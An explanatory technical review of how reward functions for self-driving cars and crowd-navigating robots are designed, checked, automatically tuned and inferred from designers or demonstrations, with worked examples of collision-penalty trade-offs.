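A reward that fails a check may still have produced a good driver. In all nine rewards, a successful trip has a higher return than a crash, so an agent that can drive safely gets a higher return by doing so than by crashing. Whether crashing has a higher return than parking matters mainly when the agent can't drive safely, because it lacks the skill or the road is too dangerous.

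Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car that is stuck behind a fixed obstacle and might drive into it because the penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the penalty for a collision. The intersection reward deducts 0.05 per second of waiting and 10 for a crash, so the two penalties are equal after 200 seconds. The intersection paper ended its episodes after 20 or 60 seconds, so its agents could not have reached that point. The flaw would matter only if someone reused the reward with a time limit above 200 seconds or with no limit.

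Knox and colleagues can't say how many of the collisions in the papers were due to the rewards, because most of the eight papers with shaped rewards evaluated their agents on other measures and didn't report the return. A trained car that crashes often may be earning as much reward as it can, or may have learned badly from a reasonable reward.

Passing the checks doesn't make a reward right either. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the fraction of the route it completes, much like the indoor progress reward. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway would then receive the same average reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though the researchers would much rather use the second taxi.

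They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would remove the need to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of a death would cost $11.60. They don't work out a full reward this way, and passenger comfort or a broken traffic law would be harder to price.

### How experts write rewards

All eight authors who described their design process to Knox and colleagues had chosen a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at what it did and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people from four US research universities design rewards this way. The participants were 17 PhD students,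 seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher, all of whom had used or studied reinforcement learning.

The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and then it has to return to the water to drink.

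Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise specifies the task exactly. All the algorithms on offer could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants added shaping.

The submitted rewards had to work wherever the food and water were. 83% of them had an optimal policy that did the task properly when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

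Booth and colleagues attribute most of these errors to people's habit of scoring each moment on its own. In the study, 83% of participants reasoned roughly that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and should get the highest reward, being only hungry is next best, and so on. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up its rewards over time.

One submitted reward gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. This ranks the four states sensibly, but an agent that stands at the water and drinks forever receives up to 0.5 per step without eating. When the food is three steps away, going back and forth to eat yields roughly 0.6 per step. When it is nine steps away, the agent often gets thirsty before it arrives and the average falls below 0.4, so the best policy is to stay at the water. The participant who submitted this reward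 had explained the same trap aloud during the session.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward can be *overfit*, meaning that it suits the algorithm the designer used but not others. They trained agents with 5,196 rewards under different discount factors and learning rates, then ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. The rankings were barely correlated, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order. For 107 rewards that the participants had tried, the correlations between pairs of learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

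Each score was an average of only ten training runs, and chance variation in the scores would push the correlations towards zero. The most extreme differences were real, however. Averaged over 1,000 runs, one reward led to about 94,000 satisfied steps over training at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

Booth and colleagues judged that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfit. All 22 had tried several rewards and settled on one that worked at least in the easy layouts. A participant counted as overfitting if any abandoned reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 satisfied steps with any of three standard algorithms. The 68% may be too high, because a typical participant tried about four rewards, which gives about nine comparisons, any of which could count as overfitting. Some cases were clear, though, such as the participant who gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with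 one of the algorithms for a reward that scored 1,031.

Overfitting also makes published comparisons less reliable. If researchers tune a reward with their own algorithm and then test a rival on it, the rival starts at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward to define the task and score the results, and a second, with whatever shaping helps, to train the agent. They studied only one small grid, where the right measure of success was known, and designers of driving rewards can't assume they know the right measure for driving.

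### Automating the checks

Abouelazm and colleagues object that the eight checks are manual and not easy to apply. They consider it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages any undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. They call for an automatic way to validate rewards and suggest starting with existing software that generates dangerous traffic scenarios.

The objection is strongest for loopholes, because nobody can list every bad behavior a car might learn. It is weaker for comparing crashing with parking, which takes a few lines of arithmetic once the reward is fully specified. The slow part for Knox and colleagues was getting the missing details from the papers' authors.

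*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) uses a *model checker*, a program that explores every state a mathematical model can reach. The tool translates a traffic scenario into such a model and searches for actions that never lead to a collision or take the car off the road. If there are none, the designer knows before training that no reward could produce a safe drive in that scenario. Otherwise, the agent can train using only those actions, so a badly weighted collision penalty can't make it crash in the model. Gu also proposes *reward automata* to help designers analyse rewards with several objectives, and reports that they greatly improve learning.

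This guarantee covers only the model, which divides the car's continuous movements into small discrete ones. In an earlier version of the tool, computing time rose exponentially with the length of the drive. The search establishes whether a drive is safe, but not whether the reward weighs safety, speed and comfort as people would.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, automate the preference check instead. A person ranks some drives, or gambles between drives, and a program ranks them by expected return. If there are no ties, their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* is

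$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Suppose a person ranks a safe trip first, then staying parked, then a trip with a 10% chance of a crash, then a certain crash. If a safe trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, the reward ranks the risky trip above staying parked but agrees with the person on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is 0.67. The CARLA reward makes the same reversal and also ranks the certain crash above staying parked, which lowers its coefficient to 0.33.

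A perfect score depends on which drives the person ranked. If the return for a crash is −100 instead of −50, the risky trip has an expected return of −1 and all six pairs agree. But driving still has a higher expected return than parking at any crash risk below about 9%, and only a ranking that included such a drive would reveal this. The coefficient also gives every reversed pair the same weight, whether it concerns a fatal crash or a slightly late arrival.

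Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty task. They picked rewards that trained good agents 41% more often when they saw the coefficient than when they saw only the reward functions, and 82% preferred having it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the idea from tuning rewards to learning them. The program does the arithmetic in seconds, but a person still has to decide which drives to compare and how to rank them.

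## Weighing arrival against collision and comfort among pedestrians

A robot crossing a busy hall can cut through the crowd, take a wide path around people or wait for a gap. Cutting through is fast but may cause a collision. Waiting is safe, but a gap may never open. A reward function for crowd navigation has to penalize hitting someone, passing uncomfortably close and arriving late, and the relative sizes of these penalties determine what the robot does.

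### The usual crowd reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, trained a robot among simulated people who walk across a circle 8 m wide. The reward after each step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -0.25 & \text{if } d_t < 0 \text{ (a collision)} \\ -0.1 + d_t/2 & \text{if } 0 \le d_t < 0.2 \\ 1 & \text{on reaching the goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $d_t$ is the smallest gap in metres between the robot and any person during the step. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) still sets out the same terms.

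The reward has no step penalty, so only discounting encourages the robot to arrive sooner. For a robot with a preferred speed of 1 m/s, a reward received $t$ seconds into the episode is discounted to $0.9^t$ of its value. The table applies this discount to a robot that crosses the circle in 8 seconds and makes four decisions per second, assuming that a collision ends the episode.

| Plan | Return |
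| --- | --- |
| Cross at once, with nobody near | 0.43 |
| Cross at once, passing 10 cm from someone for half a second | 0.37 |
| Take one second longer and keep clear of everyone | 0.39 |
| Wait five seconds, then cross safely | 0.25 |
| Never move | 0 |
| Cross at once and collide halfway | −0.16 |

Taking an extra second to avoid the close pass is only slightly better for the robot than making the pass. Gil and Sanfeliu's *Effects of a Social Force Model reward in Robot Navigation* builds on the same system but reports a discomfort penalty a quarter as large. With that penalty, the close pass returns 0.41, and the robot should make the pass.

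The collision penalty is also lenient. Crossing at once has a higher return than crossing safely one second later if the collision risk is below 7%, yet few people would accept a 7% chance of being hit to save a robot one second. The threshold rises to 30% if the safe crossing is five seconds later, and to 72% if the alternative is never moving. The last comparison is less useful because the robot can usually wait a little.

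The robot receives no discomfort penalty for passing people at more than 0.2 m, even if it startles them. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach* lists a common measure of discomfort that counts every approach within 0.5 m, so a robot that always passes people at 0.3 m avoids the penalty in training but scores poorly on this measure in testing.

### Freezing and pushing through

The "freezing robot problem" first appeared in planners that predict where everyone might walk and then look for a free path. Chen and colleagues explain that in a dense crowd, the predictions can cover the whole space, so the planner finds no safe path and the robot doesn't move.

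A trained robot can also freeze because of its reward, like the indoor robots that spun in place to avoid collisions. With a collision penalty of 10 instead of 0.25, never moving would yield a higher expected reward than crossing whenever the collision risk exceeded about 6%. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, which uses a 30-second limit, attributes most timeouts to freezing.

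Penalizing time discourages the robot from freezing but can encourage it to push through a crowd. The reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk* (2023) gives 200 for arrival, −200 for a collision and −2 for every step. It also gives 1 for each step that brings the robot closer to the goal and nothing for moving away, much like the reward that led the simulated bicycle to ride in circles. The step penalty is meant to stop the robot from collecting this bonus by oscillating near the goal. But a robot that waits 100 steps for a crowd to clear loses as much as it would in a collision.

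Three other systems also set the arrival bonus equal to the collision penalty, at 15 in *CrowdMove* (2018), 20 in *DenseCAvoid* (2020) and 0.25 in *Hyp2Nav* (2024). With these two terms alone, a dash is worthwhile up to a collision risk of 50%. But *CrowdMove* adds 2.5 per metre of progress. Ignoring discounting and the small penalty for sharp turns, an 8 m trip scores about 35 and a crash halfway scores about −5, so a dash beats standing still up to a collision risk of about 88%.

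How the simulated people behave matters as much as the reward weights. Chen and colleagues tested their robot both among people who avoid it as they avoid each other and among people who can't see it. If people always step aside, a robot that pushes through rarely incurs the collision penalty, and only the discomfort term discourages it. A larger collision penalty would do little to change this behavior, and the robot might then meet someone who doesn't step aside because they are looking at a phone.

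### An arrival bonus of 2,000 and a collision penalty of 200

He, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Seeing to Experiencing*, trained a model called S2E to steer sidewalk robots by camera. They first trained it to imitate 100 hours of recorded navigation, then used reinforcement learning in simulation. In the second stage, the reward was +2,000 for reaching the goal and −200 for a collision, and either one ended the episode.

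Ignore the other terms and discounting, and suppose the robot can either dash for the goal, with collision probability $q$, or wait for a reward of zero. By the indifference-point method used for driving rewards, dashing is better when

$$2000(1-q) - 200q > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < \frac{2000}{2200} \approx 0.91.$$

A robot that can reach the goal safely still gets more reward by doing so, so, as with the driving rewards, this does not show that the trained robot is reckless. A collision would reduce its reward by 2,200, mostly because it would lose the bonus. Raising the penalty tenfold, to 2,000, would therefore less than double the total loss.

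A short wait is again a more realistic alternative than never arriving. Suppose the goal is 50 steps away and a collision would happen halfway. With the discount factor of 0.99 that He and colleagues used, dashing beats waiting ten steps for a safe path if the collision risk is below about 8.5%. This threshold is far below 91%, but still high for a robot among pedestrians.

Leaving the walkable area also ends the episode, but the penalty is only 10, compared with 200 for a collision. A robot about to hit someone would therefore lose much less reward by swerving off the sidewalk. That may be the right choice when the alternative is hitting a pedestrian, but the robot has the same incentive to swerve to avoid a rubbish bin, and on a real street it might swerve into traffic.

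He and colleagues measured collisions in 26 photorealistic simulated scenes. The table compares the model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Scene contains | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Collisions before | Collisions after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 65 | 82 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Obstacles | 42 | 57 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Pedestrians | 63 | 74 | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| Both | 40 | 51 | 2.22 | 1.58 |

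Training on this reward reduced collisions in every kind of scene, although the 91% figure might suggest the opposite. The robot was still far from safe, averaging 1.5 collisions per episode among pedestrians. The success rate doesn't fully reflect this, because an episode can include up to two collisions and still count as a success.

Some of the rival models collided less often with pedestrians partly because they gave up early. But one rival, MBRA, completed more of the route than S2E (84% compared with 78%), succeeded almost as often (71%) and averaged 1.01 collisions, so a safer balance was possible in the same scenes. The experiments don't vary the reward weights, so they don't show whether a different reward would have achieved it. He and colleagues attribute some remaining collisions to the model's lack of 3D perception, which no penalty would fix. The S2E-PPO variant, apparently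 trained by reinforcement learning alone, succeeded in only 4% of the pedestrian episodes and averaged 1.94 collisions, so the pre-training shaped the robot's behaviour at least as much as the reward did.

The team also tested two real robots, one wheeled and one four-legged, in 25 places with five trials each. Collisions per trial fell from 0.78 to 0.60 on the wheeled robot and from 0.91 to 0.62 on the four-legged one. None of these trials included pedestrians. He and colleagues show the four-legged robot changing course when a person walks towards it, but only as a demonstration.

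### Reshaping the discomfort penalty

At each step, S2E penalises the robot by 0.001 divided by its distance in metres to the centre of the nearest obstacle, up to a maximum of 0.02. This penalty has no cut-off at 0.2 m and is smoother than the usual one, but it is tiny compared with the arrival bonus. When the goal is 50 steps away, arriving one step later reduces the reward by about 12, as much as 600 steps at the maximum proximity penalty. The reward should therefore almost never lead the robot to take a longer path for comfort.

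Other designs change what the penalty depends on. The usual penalty depends only on the nearest person, whereas *Hyp2Nav* adds a term for each person, so squeezing between two people can be penalized more than passing one. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) sets a separate discomfort distance and penalty for each type of entity, which would let a designer require more room around a child than around a pillar. It also gives partial credit for progress in episodes that end in a collision or timeout. This helps an untrained robot learn, but it also means that a collision near the goal is penalized less than one near the start.

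Gil and Sanfeliu took their penalty from the *social force model*, which describes pedestrians as if forces were acting on them. An attractive force pulls a person towards the goal at a preferred velocity, and other people and obstacles exert repulsive forces that fade exponentially with distance. In the reward, the repulsive part replaces the straight-line penalty below 0.2 m with $-0.03\,e^{-10 d_t}$. The attractive part gives the robot a small reward at every other step:

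$$r_t = k - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert k(v - v^*)\rVert^2 - 0.0001\,D,$$

where $k$ is 0.001, $v$ is the robot's velocity, $v^*$ is its preferred velocity and $D$ is its distance to the goal in metres. Arrival still earns 1 and a collision still costs 0.25.

The simulations used to test the rewards had ten people or obstacles, including a concave barrier that can trap the robot. The table gives percentages of 500 test episodes, and its last column covers episodes that ended without arrival or a collision.

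| Training | Success | Collision | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual reward, first run | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Usual reward, second run | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| Social-force reward | 86 | 2 | 12 |
| Social-force reward, less for arriving late | 91 | 3 | 6 |
| Social-force reward, $k$ tripled | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Social-force reward, robot also observes the forces | 96 | 3 | 1 |

In the table, the new reward lowered success, mostly because more robots ran out of time, but collisions hardly changed. These results do not support Gil and Sanfeliu's conclusion that the reward also raised collisions.

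The formula may explain why. The term meant to draw the robot toward the goal contains $k$ squared, so it is very small. At 8 m from the goal, a robot moving at its preferred velocity of 1 m/s earns 0.0002 per step, and one standing still earns 0.0001995. Waiting is still not the best policy, because it delays the arrival bonus, but this term gives a stuck robot almost no extra reward for moving. The late-arrival deduction seems to have helped, although every variant except the usual reward was trained only once.

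A social-force reward is meant to make a robot move in socially acceptable ways, but the experiment didn't measure whether it did. It recorded success, collisions, time and total reward, but not how close the robot came to people.

### A limit in place of a penalty

All of these rewards let a large enough bonus outweigh a collision. *Constrained reinforcement learning* takes collisions out of the sum and gives them a limit of their own:

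$$\text{maximise } J_{\text{task}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{collision} \mid \pi) \le c.$$

A common method still subtracts a penalty λ for each collision, but the designer sets a limit $c$ on the collision rate instead of setting λ. During training, the algorithm searches for a λ that meets the limit, raising it when the robot collides more often than $c$ allows and lowering it when the robot collides less often.

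Setting a limit on the collision rate is easier than choosing a collision penalty. Under the usual crowd reward, the penalty must be about 5.9, or 24 times the usual 0.25, to make the robot wait one second to avoid a 1% risk of collision. The right penalty also changes with trip length and crowd density, while a limit of one collision per hundred trips keeps its meaning.

A limit on the collision rate applies to the average over all trips. Suppose the limit is 1% and the crowd is so dense that every crossing has a 10% risk of collision. A robot that stands still on nine trips out of ten and crosses on the tenth meets the limit. If standing still and crossing are its only options, this policy is optimal. The limit also counts a brushed sleeve and a broken hip as one collision each, unless the designer sets separate limits by severity.

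A stricter approach blocks any action that could lead to a collision, as Gu's model checker does for cars. Among pedestrians, this rule brings back the original freezing problem, because people's next steps are hard to predict and almost any movement could lead to a collision if someone turned suddenly.

### Searching for the weights

Designers usually tune crowd rewards by trial and error. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, automated the process. They gave the computer a list of reward terms and a separate *true objective*, which for point-to-point driving is the probability of reaching the goal. The search then works as follows:

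1. The program chooses a weight for each reward term, at random for the first 100 trials.
2. It trains a robot with these weights for 5 million steps in a simulated floor of 23 by 18 m with no moving obstacles.
3. It scores the trained robot on the true objective, ignoring the reward used in training.
4. An optimizer uses the scores so far to propose new weights, and the cycle repeats for 1,000 trials, with 100 running at once.
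5. The program keeps the weights with the best score, then runs a similar search over the size of the neural network, this time scoring each robot by the chosen reward.

The best automatically tuned point-to-point robot scored 0.90 on the true objective, compared with 0.54 for a hand-tuned one. The gap was much smaller in three unfamiliar buildings, where the automatically tuned robot succeeded in 89% of runs and the hand-tuned one in 86.5%. The hand-tuned robot tended to twirl, alternating between forward and reverse, and took longer paths. On a second task, following waypoints, the automatically tuned robot succeeded in 98.7% of test runs and the hand-tuned one in 88.3%.

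The table shows the weights that the search found for the two tasks.

| Term | Point to point | Path following |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each step | −0.446 | −0.035 |
| Each metre from the goal or next waypoint, per step | −0.333 | −0.910 |
| Collision | −0.120 | −34.158 |
| Clearance from obstacles | +0.671 per metre | −4.769 if within 0.53 m |
| Turning, per radian per second | −0.153 | Not used |
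| Arrival | +16.081 | Not used |

In the point-to-point column, the collision penalty is only about a quarter of the penalty for one time step. The search selected these weights because the resulting robot reached its goals, which would have been difficult if it kept hitting walls. The clearance reward probably accounts for much of its caution. The path-following robot's collision penalty is nearly 300 times larger, yet both robots drive well, so it is hard to predict behaviour from a single weight without the rest of the formula.

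Chiang and colleagues ran both behaviours on a Fetch, a wheeled research robot. It drove about 240 m along planned paths in three runs without a collision. In a separate test, it reliably stopped for or avoided a person playing with a dog, although its training had included no moving obstacles.

### Rewards written by a language model

AutoRL can adjust only the reward terms it already has. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) has a large language model write the whole reward function as Python code. Judging a reward normally takes a full training run, so EvoNav revises its candidates using quick tests first and slow ones last.

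The language model starts from a simple seed reward and writes eight variants. The first stage scores these candidates without training anything, using 100 recorded scenarios with ten robot trajectories each. At each moment, the program ranks the ten trajectories by a fixed rule and by the reward the candidate function would have given them, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings. The language model receives the scores and writes new candidates by changing good ones, combining pairs or starting over. This continues for ten generations, each taking only minutes of computing time.

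In the second stage, each candidate is used to train a small policy for 8,000 steps. The language model then edits the code based on how that policy performed, including how close it came to people. This process runs for 16 rounds. The third stage repeats it for three rounds, with full policies trained for 10 million steps. At the end, the language model ranks the candidates on all the metrics together.

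Zhao and colleagues describe the seed reward's shaping term as something like the negative distance to the goal, but the printed code rewards the robot for being far from its starting point, in any direction. A robot standing 6 m from the start would earn 12 per step, more than the 10 for reaching the goal. The search evidently recovers from this flaw, which counts in its favour.

They compared the final reward with the hand-written one from CrowdNav++, an existing crowd-navigation system, and with rewards from Eureka and CARD, two other methods in which language models write rewards. Eureka trains a full policy for every candidate reward, while CARD screens candidates by comparing trajectories before training. All four robots used the same network and training procedure. The results below come from simulations in which people vary in speed and size and may change direction.

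| Reward | Success (%) | Collision (%) | Timeout (%) | Time intruding on people (%) | Closest distance (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written | 89.35 | 7.88 | 2.77 | 4.18 | 0.44 |
| Eureka | 86.71 | 10.03 | 3.26 | 7.26 | 0.44 |
| CARD | 91.35 | 6.12 | 2.53 | 7.20 | 0.42 |
| EvoNav | 93.22 | 4.47 | 2.31 | 7.71 | 0.42 |

EvoNav has the fewest collisions and timeouts, and its search cost $4.81 in computing, compared with $18.02 for CARD. But its robot spent nearly twice as much time where people were about to walk as the robot trained with the hand-written reward. When the simulated people didn't vary or change direction, this intrusion almost tripled, from 3.06% to 8.89%. Zhao and colleagues list intrusion and distance as secondary metrics, and describe EvoNav's robot as giving groups more room. That may be true in the scene they illustrate, but the averages suggest it gave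 people less room.

After the second stage, 5.85% of episodes ended in collisions and 1.35% in timeouts. Full training reduced collisions to 4.47% but raised timeouts to 2.31%, and success barely changed.

Tests that take less compute than full training are useful only if they rank candidates in much the same order. Zhao and colleagues show that the score distributions look alike at each stage, but this is weak evidence because two tests can produce the same distribution while ranking the candidates in opposite orders. The better evidence is that success rose from 90.11% with the first stage alone to 92.93% with the first two.

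### Who chooses what counts as better

Automated search sets the reward weights, but someone still has to define a good result. AutoRL's objective for point-to-point driving counts arrivals and has no term for comfort. If two rewards produce equally successful robots and one of them frightens people, the search scores both rewards the same.

A search can also improve scores by loosening the standard for success. In the path-following task, the true objective is the share of waypoints the robot reaches. AutoRL also tunes the distance that counts as reaching one, and a larger distance improves every robot's score. Chiang and colleagues regard this tuning as fitting the task to what the robot can do, and the chosen distance of 0.37 m seems reasonable, but a designer should normally fix the standard before the search begins.

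EvoNav's first-stage rule prioritizes success, then progress, then collisions, and omits comfort. The later stages do report intrusion and distance to the language model, whose final ranking determines how much intrusion to accept for fewer collisions. This trade-off is implicit in the ranking, whereas a hand-written reward makes it explicit in the formula. A designer could instead reject any reward that increases intrusion above the hand-written baseline, which would have excluded all three automated rewards in the table.

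Rare harm is harder to select against. EvoNav evaluates each full policy on 500 episodes. If a robot seriously injures someone once in 10,000 trips, there is a 95% chance that those episodes include no such injury. A perfect record over 500 trips is still compatible with a true injury rate of about one in 170, so a search that compares many candidates this way can't distinguish a very safe robot from a fairly safe one.

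Simulated tests also miss harms that the simulator doesn't model. The one failure that Chiang and colleagues saw on their Fetch robot came from obstacles too low for its laser scanner to detect, such as human feet. The simulated robot was a point moving on a floor plan, so no choice of weights could have trained it to avoid them.

The evidence on comfort is even thinner. Zhao and colleagues and Gil and Sanfeliu worked only in simulation, and He and colleagues state that their research involved no human subjects. Where these experiments measure comfort, they use distances and predicted paths rather than people's own reports. A user study could establish whether people mind the extra intrusion in EvoNav's results, and whether they mind it more than a robot that stops in a doorway.

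## Rewards inferred from designers and demonstrators

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so her reward covers only those. When the robot encounters lava, its terrain detector, which was never trained on lava, gives a meaningless reading. The reward computed from that reading is arbitrary, so the robot may drive into the lava.

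Searching for better reward weights, or having a language model write the reward, would not help Alice if the robots are tested only in worlds without lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose *inverse reward design*, in which the robot treats her reward as evidence about what she wants and takes into account the world she wrote it for.

### A written reward as evidence

The method assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that produces good behaviour, by her own true standard, in the training world. If $\tilde w$ are the weights she wrote and $w^*$ are the true ones, then

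$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ counts what the robot encounters in the training world when it follows $\tilde w$, such as grass squares. The product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is the true value of that behaviour, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward.

Suppose the training world has a dirt path of 10 squares and a grass path of 6. Alice's reward subtracts 1 per square and another 2 per grass square, so the robot takes the dirt path. Later it meets red squares, which she never mentioned. Two candidate rewards agree with hers on dirt and grass. The "danger" candidate subtracts an extra 5 for each red square, and the "treasure" candidate adds an extra 5.

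To keep the sum short, suppose Alice could have written only one other reward, which would have sent the robot over the grass. Under both candidates the dirt path is worth −10 and the grass path −18. With β = 0.5, the probability that she writes the reward she did is

$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5}+e^{-9}} \approx 0.98$$

under either candidate. If the robot started with even odds between danger and treasure, it still has even odds.

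The robot can learn something about grass from her reward. If grass carried no extra penalty, the grass path would be worth −6, and she would have written that reward with a probability of only 0.12. A robot that started with a 50% probability that grass matters would now raise it to 89%.

In the new world, the direct route has 8 squares, 3 of them red, and a detour has 14 squares of dirt.

| Route | Alice's reward, taken literally | Danger | Treasure | Average | Worst case |
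| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | −8 | −23 | 7 | −8 | −23 |
| Detour | −14 | −14 | −14 | −14 | −14 |

A robot that maximises the average of the candidate rewards drives over the red squares, as the literal robot does, because averaging reduces the candidates to a single reward and discards the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. They acknowledge that this robot also avoids good surprises. If the red squares were gold, the detour would forgo 21 points.

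The worst case also depends on where zero is set for each candidate. Adding 30 to every route under the danger candidate doesn't change which route ranks highest under it. But the direct route's worst case becomes 7 while the detour's stays at −14, so the robot would drive over the red squares. The candidates therefore need a common reference point. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by assigning zero to the average behaviour from the training world under every candidate. They suspect this worked because their test worlds resembled the training worlds.

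### Lavaland

The experiments in "Inverse Reward Design" used small grid worlds called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor reading for lava, but Alice had never needed to use it in her reward. In another, the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, so a reward that relied on the second sensor would draw the robot to lava. Inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably avoided the lava in these simple cases, whereas a robot that optimized the reward as written often did not.

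In a harder version, the robot had no lava reading and instead received 50 numbers for each square. The researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava, because rewards that penalized those unfamiliar numbers were as likely as the one it had. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. A lava square no longer looks unfamiliar if the classifier labels it as the target.

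No person wrote a reward for these tests, and in the simple versions the program picked the written reward at random. The experiments therefore show that the inference can work when its assumption holds, but not whether designers satisfy that assumption. The Hungry-Thirsty study by Booth and colleagues suggests that they often don't. If Alice's reward already fails in her training world, the robot will draw wrong conclusions from it.

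The robot also needs to know which rewards Alice could have chosen, the training environment, and the algorithm that turns a reward into behaviour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, lists all three as known. To compare her choice with every alternative, the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried a shortcut. The robot works out how it would behave under Alice's reward in the training environment, then treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times. This reduces the problem to the older one of inferring a reward from demonstrations.

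### Inferring a reward from routes

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that explains how someone behaves. People don't always take the best route, so the method needs a model of their lapses. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed one for noisy driving data. In a world where actions have predictable results, a driver takes route ξ with probability

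$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\right)}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp\left(w^{\top}\phi(\xi')\right)},$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the route's features, such as minutes on main roads and minutes in alleys. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. "Maximum entropy" means that, among all the distributions with the same average features, this one assumes the least about what else the driver prefers.

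Learning adjusts the weights until the model's average features match the driver's. Suppose a driver can take main roads for 10 minutes or an 8-minute shortcut that includes 3 minutes in alleys, and takes the main roads on eight trips out of ten. Each minute has a fixed value of −1. If alleys carry no extra penalty, the model predicts the shortcut on 88% of trips, or an average of 2.6 alley minutes per trip. The driver averages only 0.6, so the algorithm raises the extra penalty until the averages match, at 1.13 per alley minute.

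*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) trained a model of this kind on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. The model predicted the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a trip in progress. Such a model assigns rewards to kinds of road rather than to particular streets, so it can also make predictions in places the drivers never visited.

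A weighted sum of features can't express a preference such as avoiding alleys only at night unless someone supplies that combination as a feature. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the sum with a neural network. For a robot, the network can take the features of each square on a map and output the square's reward. The algorithm finds the most likely routes under those rewards, then adjusts the network to lower the reward of squares the model visits more often than the demonstrator and raise the reward of squares it visits less often.

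The network removes the need to choose features by hand, but it also allows more rewards to fit the same routes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that linear rewards carry the opposite risk. If Lavaland represented terrain by its colour values, probably no linear reward would come close to the true one, so even careful inference over linear rewards would not find it.

### Two rewards and a closed door

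Suppose a person always walks from the hall to the kitchen through a door, a distance of 6 m. There is also a 9 m route across a white carpet and a 12 m route through the garden. One reward function subtracts 1 per metre, and a second also subtracts 10 for crossing the carpet. The table gives the return of each route.

| Route | Distance only | Distance and carpet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Door | −6 | −6 |
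| Carpet | −9 | −19 |
| Garden | −12 | −12 |

Both rewards explain the person's route perfectly. When the door closes, a robot with the first reward walks across the carpet and a robot with the second goes through the garden. More demonstrations with the door open would not distinguish the two rewards, because the person would keep using the door.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that this ambiguity remains even with unlimited demonstrations from a perfect expert. The reward is almost unconstrained in places the expert never visits. The only restriction is that it must not make leaving the expert's route worthwhile. In the example, a bonus of 2 for the carpet also fits, but a bonus of 4 doesn't, because the carpet route would then beat the door. A bonus of 100 fits too if stepping off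 the usual route carries a penalty of 98.

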